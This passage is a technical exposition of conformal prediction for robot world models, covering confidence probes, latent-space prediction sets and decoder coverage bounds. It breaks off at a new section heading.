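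The maps also showed low confidence at many visible faults. In one video, a green object suddenly appears in the gripper and changes shape, and the probe assigns low confidence to it and to parts of the scene hidden behind the arm. The relation between confidence and error was weaker overall. On Bridge, the correlation was −0.37 for the version with a fixed threshold and −0.17 for the flexible one. For the version with bins it was positive, meaning that more confident elements tended to have larger errors, until Mei and colleagues limited the bins to errors of 0.2 or less. In a separate comparison, the variance among several generated videos had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, slightly stronger than C3's −0.36, but this method requires generating every video several times.

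A confidence of this kind is calibrated if 90% of all elements with confidence 0.9 are accurate. This claim differs in several respects from that of a 90% prediction set, although an engineer might confuse the two.

Calibration is measured over all elements together, so a failure in a small region may barely affect it. Mei and colleagues use an autoencoder that turns a 256 by 256 frame into a 32 by 32 grid with four channels, or 4,096 elements. A 20 by 20 pixel block touches about 1% of them. Suppose the probe outputs 0.95 everywhere, the background elements are accurate 96% of the time, and the block's elements are never accurate. Overall accuracy is then $0.99 \times 0.96 = 0.95$, so the calibration error is almost zero, although the map is wrong about the block in every frame.

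A frame can be likely to contain errors even when confidence in each element is high. If all 4,096 elements have a well-calibrated confidence of 0.99, about 41 of them will be inaccurate on average. If the errors were independent, a frame with no inaccurate elements would almost never occur.

Conformal coverage does not depend on the quality of the model, whereas Mei and colleagues prove that their confidence is calibrated only if training reaches the best possible probe and, as they point out, only for the distribution of the training data. Real training falls short of this, and the measured gaps between confidence and accuracy show by how much. If confidence is too high in the worst DROID bin, an element there with a reported confidence of 0.90 is accurate only about 73% of the time. The result can also depend on how the confidence maps are produced. When they used diffusion forcing, which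 gives each frame a separate noise level, the average gap rose to about 0.33 because the probe's confidence became much too low.

Mei and colleagues knew of only one earlier method for quantifying the uncertainty of video models, and it gives a single confidence for each video. They tested their own method on recorded trajectories of robot arms. These tests are weak evidence about large interactive environment models, which generate an explorable scene frame by frame in response to a user's inputs. Testing coverage on such a model would require many independent sessions and a real or simulated environment that receives the same inputs, to supply the true next frame. If the scene exists only as a text description, there is no true frame to cover, and one could at most calibrate an admissibility check.

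For the robot arm, the engineer can build a guarantee on top of C3. The flexible version of the probe lets her find, for each element, the threshold $\varepsilon$ at which confidence reaches 0.9. She can use these thresholds as the lengths $\tilde l$ and $\tilde u$ in the interval method and calibrate the factor $\lambda$ on held-out trajectories, again counting each trajectory as one case. With the 110 test trajectories from Bridge and $\delta = 0.1$, Hoeffding's margin would be 0.102, so she would need more trajectories or a tighter bound even to guarantee that 90% of the elements lie in their intervals. The guarantee would cover values in the autoencoder's compressed space, and she would still have to find out how far the block can move on the table while those values stay within $\varepsilon$.

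## Measuring prediction error in a learned latent space

To score a prediction of the next latent state, the engineer needs the true one, and she gets it from the model's own encoder.

### Where the true latent state comes from

With a feature-prediction model, she encodes the image that the camera records after the push and subtracts the predicted latent state. The difference is the residual:

$$e = \mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1}) - \mathrm{pred}\big(\mathrm{enc}(o_t), a_t\big).$$

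A small residual shows that the predictor anticipated the encoder's output, which is not the same as getting the block right.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, built such sets for a released DINO-WM model and real robot footage. Their data are 192 one-step transitions from 15 episodes in which a Franka arm picked, pushed and folded objects. The input is two camera frames and the matching arm movements, and the target is the frozen encoder's output for the next recorded frame. The score is the root-mean-square error, which is the length of $e$ divided by the square root of the number of entries, so it ranks cases in the same order as the length. With the policy unchanged, sets designed for 90% coverage contained about 90% of the targets and had a radius of about 1.18. Calibration and test draws came from the same 192 transitions, so this result tests whether the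 method was calculated correctly more than how well it works on new robot movements.

The radius of 1.18 is in DINOv2 feature units, and no formula converts it to millimetres. It is also an average over all the patch vectors in the grid. If the block fills nine of 256 patches and the prediction is perfect in the rest, the error in those nine can reach $1.18 \times \sqrt{256/9} \approx 6.3$ with the target still inside the set.

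In an RSSM the target is the posterior distribution, so encoding the same image twice can give two different codes. If the engineer draws one code independently for each case, the scores stay exchangeable and the coverage proof holds, but the stated coverage probability is also an average over these random draws. The set might contain one code drawn for an image but not another code drawn for the same image.

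The posterior also depends on the past. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) writes the encoder as $\mathcal E(z_t \mid o_{\le t})$, conditioned on every observation so far. Two identical final images can have different targets if the frames before them differed. The engineer therefore has to build up the encoder's memory during calibration the same way the robot will in use. If she calibrates on recordings with fifty earlier frames and the robot starts predicting after three, the new score is not exchangeable with the calibration scores.

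### A constant encoder has perfect coverage

Suppose training has collapsed, so that the encoder returns the same vector $c$ for every image and the predictor always outputs $c$. If the engineer calibrates this model on nine pushes, all nine scores are zero, so $\hat q = 0$ and the prediction set is the single point $c$. After the next push, the encoder returns $c$ again whether the block is on the table or on the floor, so the set has 100% coverage with radius zero.

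The guarantee still holds, because a row of zeros is exchangeable.

Model builders train against collapse in several ways. Maes and colleagues project the latent states onto 1,024 random directions and penalise any projection whose distribution departs from a standard Gaussian. A constant encoder would incur this penalty in every direction. *VJEPA* (2026) describes a model that predicts a distribution over latent states, and proves that a constant context encoder cannot be optimal for the model's loss if the targets vary. Collapse can also occur in only some directions. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) defines a direction as collapsed when the variance of the latent states along it vanishes, and a prediction set needs no width in such a direction.

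An encoder can pass all these tests and still lose information that planning needs. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) uses a task in which planning requires the positions of two balls. A LeWorldModel trained on this task with its Gaussian term had well-spread latent states, but the distance between two latent states did not reflect the position of the ball that the actions control. A tight, valid set around the predicted latent state could therefore allow almost any position for that ball. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) describes the same weakness in terms of actions, where two actions with different physical effects may lead to nearly identical predicted changes in the latent state.

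One reason is the training objective. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that these models learn to keep what helps predict another latent state and to discard what they cannot predict. When a push catches a corner of the block, it is hard to predict how far the block will spin, so an encoder could lower its prediction loss by ignoring the block's angle. The engineer therefore cannot choose between two encoders by the size of their prediction sets, because the one with the smaller set may ignore more of the scene.

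### Distance in many dimensions

The simplest score is the length of the error, $\lVert e \rVert$, which makes the prediction set a ball around the predicted latent state. If the errors in the 192 numbers in LeWorldModel's latent state were independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1, this length would hardly vary from case to case, as with the noisy camera frames. It would be about $\sqrt{192} \approx 13.9$, and 90% of lengths would fall below 14.7, the radius of the 90% ball.

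The ball extends 14.7 standard deviations in every direction. If one direction in the latent space corresponds to the block's position, the set contains states in which only the position is wrong, by 14.7 standard deviations. An error this large in the position has a probability below $10^{-48}$. A 90% interval for the position alone extends 1.64 standard deviations on each side.

| Numbers in the latent state | Radius of the 90% ball | Half-width of the 90% cube | Calibration cases for a finite 90% threshold |
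|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 9 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 2.56 | 9 |
| 192 | 14.7 | 3.46 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 32.5 | 3.88 | 9 |

The last column is constant because each push contributes one score, however many numbers went into it, and the coverage proof uses only the rank of the new score. The dimension also doesn't affect how much coverage varies between calibration sets. But the set grows with dimension, and the worst case that the engineer has to consider gets worse. If she rejects a push whenever the 192-dimensional ball contains a state with the block on the floor, she will reject some safe pushes.

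She can get a smaller worst case along each coordinate by using the largest single error, $\max_j |e_j|$, as the score, which makes the set a cube with the half-widths in the table. But the corners of the 192-dimensional cube lie 48 standard deviations from its centre, so the cube is a poor choice if the block's position depends on many coordinates. If she knows the relevant direction $w$ (a unit vector) before calibrating, the score $|w^\top e|$ gives the same interval of 1.64 standard deviations on each side as before. The guarantee then covers only that direction, and she needs measured block positions to find the direction.

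Real errors are unlikely to be independent, which makes the radius smaller. If the predictor's errors vary appreciably in only ten of the 192 directions, the radius is about 4. The Gaussian term in LeWorldModel's training spreads out the latent states but does not directly control the errors, so she would have to measure how many directions the errors occupy.

### Ellipsoids with a learned shape

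A ball has the same width in every direction and for every push. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, replace it with an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the situation, for use in a robust planner named SLS². Their encoder and predictor follow LeWorldModel, with some changes to training. The latent state $s$ consists of the encoded image and its recent changes, and $u$ is the action. A separate network takes both and outputs a covariance matrix $\Sigma(s,u)$. They train it on the residuals with the Gaussian loss

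$$\tfrac12\big(e^\top \Sigma(s,u)^{-1} e + \log\det\Sigma(s,u)\big).$$

The first term penalises a matrix that is too small for the error that occurred, and the second penalises one that is larger than necessary. Nath and colleagues do not assume that the result is calibrated. They compute the score

$$r_i = e_i^\top \Sigma(s_i,u_i)^{-1} e_i$$

on held-out transitions, take the conformal quantile $q$ of these scores, and use the set

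$$\mathcal E(s,u) = \{\, e : e^\top \Sigma(s,u)^{-1} e \le q \,\}.$$

Calibration corrects any error in the overall scale of the predicted variances. If the network makes every variance four times too small, every score is four times too large, and so is $q$. The two factors cancel, so the ellipsoid is the same as with the correct variances.

Calibration doesn't correct errors in the learned covariance that differ between situations. *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) describes a case where the outcome is noisier for half of the inputs, so a single threshold covers the quiet half too often and the noisy half too rarely. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1 on pushes through the middle of the block and 2 on pushes that catch a corner, and both kinds are equally common. A 90% threshold on the plain error is about 2.6, which covers 99%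 of the middle pushes and 81% of the corner pushes. A covariance network that has learned both standard deviations gives 90% on each. If the network swaps them, calibration still gives 90% on average, but it covers practically 100% of the middle pushes and 80% of the corner pushes, and the intervals for the middle pushes are twice as wide as those for the corner pushes. Kiyani and colleagues learn groups of inputs from the calibration data and give each group its own threshold. With unlimited data, the mean squared gap between the coverage at each input and the target shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt m$ as the number of groups $m$ grows.

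Dimension still affects the size of the ellipsoid. With 192 Gaussian errors and a perfect covariance matrix, $q$ is about 217, so the ellipsoid extends $\sqrt{217} \approx 14.7$ standard deviations along each axis. It improves on the ball because it is narrower in directions where the errors are small. Learning its shape takes more data as the dimension grows, since a covariance matrix for 192 numbers has 18,528 separate entries. This data comes from the training set, though, and a badly learned matrix makes the ellipsoid less precise without reducing its marginal coverage.

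Including the recent changes in the state also makes the ellipsoid somewhat larger than necessary. The previous encoded image is already known when the model predicts, so the next encoded image determines the next change exactly. But the ellipsoid extends in all directions, so it contains states that no camera frame could produce, because their change does not match their encoded image.

### Likelihood and divergence

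An RSSM already outputs a distribution, the prior, so an engineer can use its negative log-likelihood as the score. For a Gaussian prior over $d$ numbers with covariance $\Sigma$, and $e$ the difference between the target code and the prior mean, this is

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac12 e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e + \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma + \tfrac d2\log 2\pi.$$

The set contains every code whose density exceeds a fixed level. Unlike the ellipsoid of Nath and colleagues, this set can be empty in high dimensions because of the $\log\det$ term. Suppose the prior has standard deviation 1 in all 192 directions on almost every calibration push, so that the set allows $e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e$ up to about 217. If the prior's standard deviations double on a difficult push, the $\log\det$ term rises from 0 to $192 \log 4 \approx 266$. This exceeds 217, so the set is empty. An engineer who approves a push when every member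 of its set is safe would approve this one, since the set has no members. She has to treat an empty set as a failed check.

Seo and Bajcsy compare the two distributions directly. Their score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the RSSM's training loss already contains,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal E(z_t\mid o_{\le t}) \,\|\, f_z(z_t \mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big),$$

where $f_z$ is the prior. They take the largest score in each recorded trajectory and calibrate a threshold on these maxima. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the posterior then stays within that divergence of the prior at every step of a new trajectory.

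This divergence measures more than the prediction error. For a single latent number with prior mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and posterior mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals

$$\tfrac12\big(\sigma^2 + m^2 - 1 - \log\sigma^2\big).$$

A posterior centred exactly on the prior mean, with $\sigma = 0.1$, has a score of 1.8 nats, the same as a posterior with $\sigma = 1$ centred 1.9 standard deviations away. In the first case the prediction was right and the image only made it sharper. The score can also be large for a good model if the outcome is truly random. Seo and Bajcsy use a simulated car whose steering randomly reverses, so each action has two possible results. A single Gaussian prior has to spread over both, and the posterior narrows to one of them once the image arrives.

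The divergence ball does not by itself exclude any latent state, because it is a set of distributions and a Gaussian distribution has nonzero density everywhere. Seo and Bajcsy also warn that a state can have a high likelihood under the prior even if no real situation would produce it. They therefore add a second calibrated condition, which limits how often a distribution in the set may produce latent states unlike those in the training data.

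An RSSM can fail in a similar way to the constant encoder. If the posterior ignores the new image and copies the prior, the divergence is zero on every push, and so is the calibrated threshold. The reconstruction loss discourages this because the decoder needs information from the image to draw it. This applies only to details that take up enough pixels to affect the loss.

### Sets of codes

If the latent state is discrete, the prediction set is a list of codes. Suppose a code consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, and the prior treats the variables as independent. There are $32^{32}$ codes, about $10^{48}$. The negative log-likelihood still works as a score:

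$$s(z) = -\sum_{i=1}^{32}\log p_i(z_i).$$

The list contains the codes whose probability exceeds the calibrated level, and a computer can test whether a given code is on it without writing out the whole list.

Suppose the prior is exactly right, and for each variable it gives one value a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other 31 values. The most likely code then has a probability of only $0.9^{32} \approx 3.4\%$. On average, 3.2 of the 32 variables take an unlikely value, and for 90% coverage the list has to include every code with up to five unlikely values, which is about 5.8 trillion codes.

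The engineer could instead make a short list of values for each variable. For one variable, the most likely value alone gives 90% coverage. To cover all 32 variables at once without assuming independence, she would divide the 10% error rate by 32, so each list would need 99.7% coverage. With the probabilities above, each list would have to include all 32 values, so the set would exclude nothing.

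### Freezing and rescaling the latent space

The rank argument needs a score function that does not depend on the calibration cases. Here the score function includes the encoder and the predictor, so the engineer has to freeze both before she calibrates. If she trains the encoder further afterwards, the old threshold no longer applies, because it is a distance in the previous latent space. If the calibration images were also among the training images, their errors are likely to be smaller than those on new images, because training adjusted the encoder and the predictor to make those latent states predictable. The threshold would then be too low.

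Fixing the weights may not be enough to keep the latent space fixed. LeWorldModel's encoder ends in a projection with batch normalisation, which during training rescales each value using the other images processed at the same time. If the network stays in training mode, an image's latent state depends on the other images in its batch, so errors measured on large batches during calibration won't match those of a robot that processes one frame at a time. Calibration therefore also requires fixing the normalisation constants and turning off the predictor's dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training.

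Freezing the encoder keeps the latent space fixed, so a threshold set on Monday refers to the same distances on Friday. But those distances may not correspond to anything physical. Suppose one latent coordinate tracks the block's position in millimetres and another tracks the brightness of the room, and both have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1. The circle that covers 90% of errors has a radius of 2.1, so it limits the position error to 2.1 mm. Multiplying the brightness coordinate by ten preserves the information in the encoding, but brightness errors then dominate the distance. The radius needed for 90% coverage rises to about 16.5, and the set permits a position error of 16.5 mm.

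LeWorldModel's Gaussian term fixes the scale by pushing the latent states towards the same spread in every direction. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) notes that this does not specify which directions of variation matter. If a direction encodes the block's position linearly, and the position has a standard deviation of 100 mm in the training data, then one latent unit corresponds to 100 mm. In another direction, one unit might cover the full range of lighting in the recordings.

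Some scores are less sensitive to such changes than others. Stretching or rotating the whole space does not change the ellipsoidal score $e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e$ if $\Sigma$ is transformed to match, so this score corrects for the brightness coordinate in the example. A nonlinear warp does change the score, because residuals in the new space are no longer simple functions of those in the old one. A warp also changes the log-likelihood, by a term that depends on how much the map stretches the space at each point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence stays the same under any invertible map applied to both distributions, but it cannot account for information that the encoder has dropped.

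Results from planners suggest that distance in these latent spaces is informative but unreliable. When Nath and colleagues had a real two-armed robot move a rope to match a goal image, the distance to the goal fell in latent space and physical space together. On Push-T, their planner succeeded far more often than the models they compared it with, but still in only 52% of trials. They attribute this to its reliance on straight-line latent distance, which treats all directions as equally important, and propose learning a distance that reflects how long it takes to get from one state to another.

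### Scoring through the network's output

Teng, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Inference with Feature Conformal Prediction*, avoid the encoder-defined target. They split a trained network into early layers $f$, which compute features, and a head $g$, which turns features into the output. The true output $Y$ is known, but the features have no true value. They call any vector $v$ with $g(v) = Y$ a surrogate feature, and the score is the distance from the network's features to the nearest one:

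$$s(X,Y) = \inf_{v:\, g(v)=Y} \lVert v - f(X) \rVert.$$

Finding the nearest surrogate feature $v$ exactly is hard, so the method starts at $f(X)$ and takes a fixed number of gradient steps that bring $g(v)$ closer to $Y$. Calibration gives a ball in feature space, which the head maps to a set of outputs. The head stretches the space unevenly, so balls of the same size can map to output sets of different widths.

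The gain can be large. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, where the output is one number per pixel and the score depends on the worst pixel, ordinary conformal sets had an average width of 40.15 and the feature version 1.03, both with about 91% coverage. The feature version's widest intervals were at the edges of objects. On ImageNet photographs classified with ResNet-50, its sets averaged 2.14 labels, against 2.57 for the best earlier method. With ShuffleNet, a smaller network, there was no gain. Teng and colleagues also found no advantage with an untrained network, which supports their explanation that the method benefits from well-learned features. They computed the widths with a relaxation that overestimates the set and the coverage with the gradient search, so the two figures describe slightly different sets.

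In a world model, $f$ would be everything up to the predicted latent state, $g$ the decoder and $Y$ the real next frame. A constant encoder would no longer score zero, because $Y$ comes from the camera. But a decoder that turns 192 numbers into 150,528 can produce only a set of frames with at most 192 dimensions, and a real frame with camera noise almost never lies in that set. When it doesn't, no latent state decodes exactly to the real frame, so there is no surrogate feature, the exact score is infinite, and the prediction set contains everything. The gradient search returns a finite number only because it stops. The engineer could instead accept any latent state that decodes to within a tolerance of the real frame. A 90% set would then mean that, nine times out of ten, some latent state in the ball decodes to nearly the right picture. If the tolerance is on the average pixel error, that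 picture may again lack the block.

### Intervals on named attributes

The engineer might prefer separate intervals on the block's position and angle to a region in the whole latent space. Sankaranarayanan, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022) construct separate intervals of this kind for image restoration in *Semantic uncertainty intervals for disentangled latent spaces*. They use the latent space of StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a latent vector into a photograph-like image. This space is disentangled, meaning that each coordinate controls a single visible attribute, such as hair colour or whether a person wears glasses.

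An encoder trained on damaged images predicts a best guess, a lower quantile and an upper quantile for each attribute, and the intervals are calibrated as in the pixelwise method. To display an attribute's interval, a generator produces one image with the attribute at its lower end and one with it at its upper end, holding the other attributes at their best guesses. For a blurred picture of a simple object, the two images showed a cylinder and a sphere. For a portrait with the eyes masked, the interval included faces with and without glasses.

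As with pixels, the guarantee limits only the average fraction of attributes that the intervals miss. With ten attributes and a limit of 10%, the intervals could miss the block's position in every image.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues know the true attribute values because they generated the images themselves, by drawing a latent vector, producing an image from it and then damaging the image. They can make as many calibration cases as they like this way. A photograph of a real face comes with no latent vector, so they search for one whose generated image looks like the photograph and treat it as the truth, although several vectors may give the same image. For real faces, they show example pictures but report no measured coverage.

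They state that the method does not guarantee a disentangled latent space, and in a feature-prediction model the space probably isn't disentangled. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) distinguishes collapse from a subtler failure, in which the latent state keeps all the information about the scene but each coordinate mixes several physical factors. LeWorldModel's loss does not prevent this, because rotating the whole latent space and adjusting the predictor to match leaves the prediction error unchanged and the latent states just as close to a standard Gaussian. Training therefore does not favor a version in which one coordinate is the block's position, and a calibrated interval on coordinate 17 may be an interval on a blend of position, angle and lighting.

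## From a latent set back to images

The engineer can turn a latent set into a set of images by collecting every image that the encoder maps into the latent set, or by running the decoder on every vector in it. The two sets of images differ because the encoder compresses images, and only the first keeps the coverage of the latent set.

### Every image that encodes into the set

Let $Y$ be the real next frame and $C$ a latent set with $\mathbb P(\mathrm{enc}(Y) \in C) \ge 1-\alpha$. The pre-image of $C$ is

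$$\mathrm{enc}^{-1}(C) = \{\, o : \mathrm{enc}(o) \in C \,\}.$$

By this definition, $Y$ belongs to the pre-image exactly when $\mathrm{enc}(Y)$ belongs to $C$. The two statements describe the same event, so they have the same probability. The argument makes no assumption about the encoder and does not need a decoder. (In an RSSM the encoder also reads the memory, so the pre-image depends on the frames that came before.)

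Checking whether a given image belongs to the pre-image takes one pass through the encoder. Listing all the members is impossible, because there are about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels and no formula describes which of them a deep network maps into $C$. If the encoder were a linear map to 192 numbers, the images sharing one latent state would fill 150,336 of the 150,528 dimensions, and a nonlinear encoder usually leaves about as many dimensions free. Most of these images would be patterns that no camera records, but some might be real photographs of physically different tables.

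The engineer therefore can't approve a push by confirming that every image in the pre-image shows the block on the table. The pre-image does reveal a collapsed encoder, though, because such an encoder maps every image to the same point, so the pre-image of its latent set contains every image.

### Why the decoded set can miss every frame

The decoded set $\mathrm{dec}(C) = \{\mathrm{dec}(z) : z \in C\}$ is much easier to use, because the engineer can sample vectors from $C$ and look at the decoded images. But if $\mathrm{enc}(Y)$ lies in $C$, only the reconstruction $\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(Y))$ is guaranteed to lie in $\mathrm{dec}(C)$, and the frame $Y$ itself may lie outside $\mathrm{dec}(C)$.

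Suppose an image has two pixels, $Y = (U, V)$, whose values are independent standard Gaussians. The encoder keeps $U$ and drops $V$, and the decoder returns $(z, 0)$, since 0 is the best guess for $V$. The interval $C = [-1.645, 1.645]$ covers the latent state with probability 90%. Its pre-image under the encoder is a vertical strip in the plane, which contains the real image 90% of the time. The decoded set is a line segment, and the real image lies on it only if $V = 0$, which has probability zero.

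A decoder that takes in 192 numbers has the same problem as the method of Teng and colleagues. Camera noise puts the real frame off the thin surface of frames the decoder can produce, so the decoded set contains it with probability zero, however large $C$ is. Rounding to whole grey levels makes the probability positive in principle, but one decoded frame would have to match the real one in all 150,528 numbers.

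The decoded set $\mathrm{dec}(C)$ inherits the coverage of the latent set $C$ in one case, when $\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(o)) = o$ for every frame $o$ that can occur, because the reconstruction is then the frame itself. A noise-free simulator with a very good autoencoder might come close to this.

### Adding the reconstruction error

The engineer can repair the decoded set by measuring how far real frames lie from their reconstructions and enlarging the set by that distance:

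1. Build a latent set $C$ that misses $\mathrm{enc}(Y)$ with probability at most $\alpha_1$.
2. On the frames recorded after the calibration pushes, compute the reconstruction errors $R_i = \lVert Y_i - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(Y_i)) \rVert$.
3. Let $\rho$ be the conformal quantile of these errors at level $1-\alpha_2$.
4. Return every image within $\rho$ of some decoded vector:

$$C_\rho = \{\, o : \lVert o - \mathrm{dec}(z) \rVert \le \rho \ \text{for some } z \in C \,\}.$$

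For the proof, suppose that $\mathrm{enc}(Y)$ lies in $C$ and that the reconstruction error of $Y$ is at most $\rho$. Then $z = \mathrm{enc}(Y)$ is a vector in $C$ whose decoded image is within $\rho$ of $Y$, so $Y$ lies in $C_\rho$. The set can therefore miss $Y$ only if at least one of the two conditions fails. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is the union bound, so

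$$\mathbb P(Y \in C_\rho) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2 .$$

The union bound holds even if the two failures are dependent, so both thresholds can be computed from the same calibration pushes. The encoder and decoder must be frozen and must not have been trained on the calibration frames.

In the two-pixel example, with $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0.05$, the segment runs from −1.96 to 1.96 and $\rho$ is also 1.96. The guaranteed coverage is 90%, but the actual coverage is about 95% because the enlarged set also extends past the ends of the segment.

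A larger example is the noisy camera from the discussion of generated samples, with frames of 256 by 256 pixels, noise of 5 grey levels, and a block of 20 by 20 pixels that differs from the table by 80 levels. If the latent state records the block's position and the decoder draws the noise-free frame perfectly, the reconstruction error is just the camera noise. Its length is about $5\sqrt{196{,}608} \approx 2{,}217$, with a 95% quantile of about 2,223. With a 95% latent set, the repaired set covers the real frame at least 90% of the time, while the decoded set alone almost never covers it.

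The repair also adds frames that $C$ does not allow. Shifting the block by $s$ pixels changes $120s$ of the numbers in the frame by 80 levels each, a distance of $80\sqrt{120s}$. This stays below 2,223 for shifts of up to six pixels, so the set contains frames with the block six pixels, almost a third of its width, beyond any position that $C$ allows. It also contains frames in which nearly two thirds of the block's pixels have taken the colour of the table. Erasing the whole block changes the frame by a distance of 2,771, so an empty table is just outside the set. If the decoder made errors of 4 grey levels per number on top of the noise, $\rho$ would rise to about 2,840, and the set would include the empty table as well.

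She can also choose how to divide the error rate between the latent set and the reconstruction bound. The length of the noise hardly varies from frame to frame, so a 99% reconstruction bound is only about 2,225. Setting $\alpha_2 = 0.01$ for that bound leaves $\alpha_1 = 0.09$ for the latent set, which makes the set smaller. The 99% bound requires at least 99 calibration frames.

Unlike the size of a latent set, $\rho$ gives some indication of how much information the encoder keeps. Suppose again that the block is equally likely to stop in any of 40 separate places, and that the encoder has collapsed. The best the decoder can do is return the average frame, which shows a faint block at every place. The typical reconstruction error is then about 3,520, against 2,217 for the encoder that records the position. But losing a detail raises the error noticeably only if the detail changes enough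 pixels. If the block were only 5 by 5 pixels, the same collapse would raise the error by less than 5%, to about 2,320.

### Calibrating after decoding

The union bound treats the prediction error and the reconstruction error separately. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Calibrated Multiple-Output Quantile Regression with Representation Learning*, calibrate them together in the space of the outcome. They wanted prediction sets of flexible shape for outcomes with several numbers, such as a drug's effect and its side effects. Directional quantile regression, an existing method, estimates a low quantile of $u^\top Y$ for every direction $u$ and keeps the points that lie above all these quantiles. The resulting region is always convex, so if the outcomes form a V, it fills in the space between the arms.

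Feldman and colleagues therefore train a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that encodes the outcome given the input and pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian, whose high-density regions are convex. They fit the directional quantiles to the codes and decode the resulting region, which can then take any shape. The coverage guarantee holds even if decoding the code of $Y$ doesn't return $Y$, because calibration happens after decoding. *CONTRA* (Fang, Tan and Huang, 2026) describes the procedure as placing balls around decoded points from the latent region and calibrating their common radius on real outcomes. The radius compensates for errors in both the latent region and the autoencoder, so a poor autoencoder makes the set larger but leaves its marginal coverage intact.

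The latent region needs this correction even when the codes are perfectly Gaussian. Cutting off 10% of the codes in every direction leaves a ball of radius 1.28, which contains 56% of the codes when there are two latent numbers, 35% when there are three, and practically none when there are 192.

Computing the distance from a real outcome to the decoded region is the slowest step. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reliability*, timed a version that lays a grid with five points per axis over the latent space, using 4,000 calibration cases. Calibration took 433 seconds with eight latent numbers and 122,795 seconds, about 34 hours, with twelve. With 192, the grid would have about $10^{134}$ points. The engineer could instead decode a few hundred random points from the latent region, but the resulting set resembles the balls of Wang and colleagues and has the same problem with camera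 noise.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Reduced-Order Surrogate Models Applied to Cloud Microphysics* (Katona, de Jong and Gunawardena, 2025) compares calibration at different stages of a model of this kind, which predicts how small droplets merge into rain. The model's state is the share of liquid in each of 64 droplet sizes. An autoencoder reduces these shares to three numbers, and a simple differential equation moves them and a fourth number, the total mass of liquid, forward in time. The data came from a cloud simulation, with 494 training samples and 124 test samples, each recorded at 61 times ten seconds apart.

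Katona and colleagues calibrated three kinds of error separately. For the autoencoder, they compared the true droplet sizes with their reconstruction. For the latent dynamics, they compared the predicted latent numbers with the encoded true state. For the whole pipeline, they compared the decoded prediction with the true droplet sizes. They used split conformal prediction and CV+, which trains the model 20 times and scores each sample with a model that was not trained on it. The table gives the percentage of true values inside the intervals, with the standard deviation across outputs and times in brackets.

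| Part of the model | Split, 90% target | Split, 99% target | CV+, 90% target | CV+, 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 87.7 (4.3) | 97.3 (2.2) | 89.0 (3.1) | 98.3 (1.4) |
| Latent dynamics alone | 86.9 (11.8) | 96.5 (12.5) | 91.1 (13.0) | 98.0 (12.7) |
| Whole pipeline | 87.4 (4.6) | 97.5 (1.9) | 90.5 (3.6) | 98.5 (1.3) |

Each part has its own calibration, so the average coverage is similar in all three rows, and the rows don't show how latent coverage carries over to the droplet sizes. The split results fall a little short of their targets, partly because the formula uses quantiles of the errors without the $n+1$ correction. With about 124 calibration cases, omitting the correction alone lowers 90% coverage by roughly 1.4 points.

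Coverage varies far more for the latent dynamics, which Katona and colleagues attribute to prediction quality varying more across times and variables. The results also fit a more specific explanation, that the latent intervals at one of the 61 times never contained the truth and those at all the other times almost always did. Average coverage would then be about 98%, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points. CV+ gave 98.0% and 12.7 at the 99% level. The time with zero coverage could be the starting time, where there is nothing to predict yet and the interval may have no width. The published averages are not enough to confirm this explanation.

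The interval widths are more informative about the model. The autoencoder's intervals stayed about equally wide throughout. The latent dynamics' intervals widened quickly at first and then more slowly, while the whole pipeline's intervals widened almost linearly. Katona and colleagues conclude that improving the autoencoder would probably help more than refining the dynamics. Each interval is for one droplet size at one time, so, like the intervals for single pixels, these intervals don't guarantee coverage of the whole state.

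### Invertible maps

Decoding loses no coverage if the map between latent vectors and outcomes is a bijection, meaning that every outcome corresponds to exactly one latent vector. Fang and colleagues use a normalizing flow, a network built from invertible steps, to turn a Gaussian vector $z$ into an outcome $y = t(z, x)$ for an input $x$. The nonconformity score is the length of the real outcome's latent vector, $\lVert t^{-1}(y, x) \rVert$. The conformal quantile of these lengths is the radius of a ball around the origin, and the flow maps this ball to the prediction set. A latent vector lies in the ball exactly when its outcome lies in the prediction set, so the pre-image and the decoded set are the same and the coverage carries over exactly. This holds even if the flow is badly trained, although the set is then larger than necessary.

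In tests with a 90% target, coverage on ten datasets was between 87% and 91%. Coverage was lowest on a dataset with only 154 calibration cases. For predictions of river flow at four sites, the set had about half the volume of the balls around generated samples (59 versus 113).

The flow's set is always connected, which Fang and colleagues count as an advantage because it makes the set easier to interpret. But for the push that leaves the block near either 30 or 60 mm, the set must include the gap between the two, as a single interval does. The set also can't have a hole, because a ball has none. On ring-shaped data, the flow's set was about one and a half times as large as the set made of balls.

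The outcomes in these tests have at most four dimensions, and Fang and colleagues warn that higher-dimensional outcomes need more data and more complicated flows. A flow for camera frames would need a latent vector with as many numbers as the frame, which gives up the compression that makes a world model practical. A second version of the method fits a flow to the errors of any existing predictor. The engineer could apply it to a latent predictor and get a latent set of flexible shape. The flow would then transfer the set exactly only as far as the latent state, and she would still need the pre-image or a reconstruction bound to reach the images.

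### Assuming that the decoder recovers the distribution

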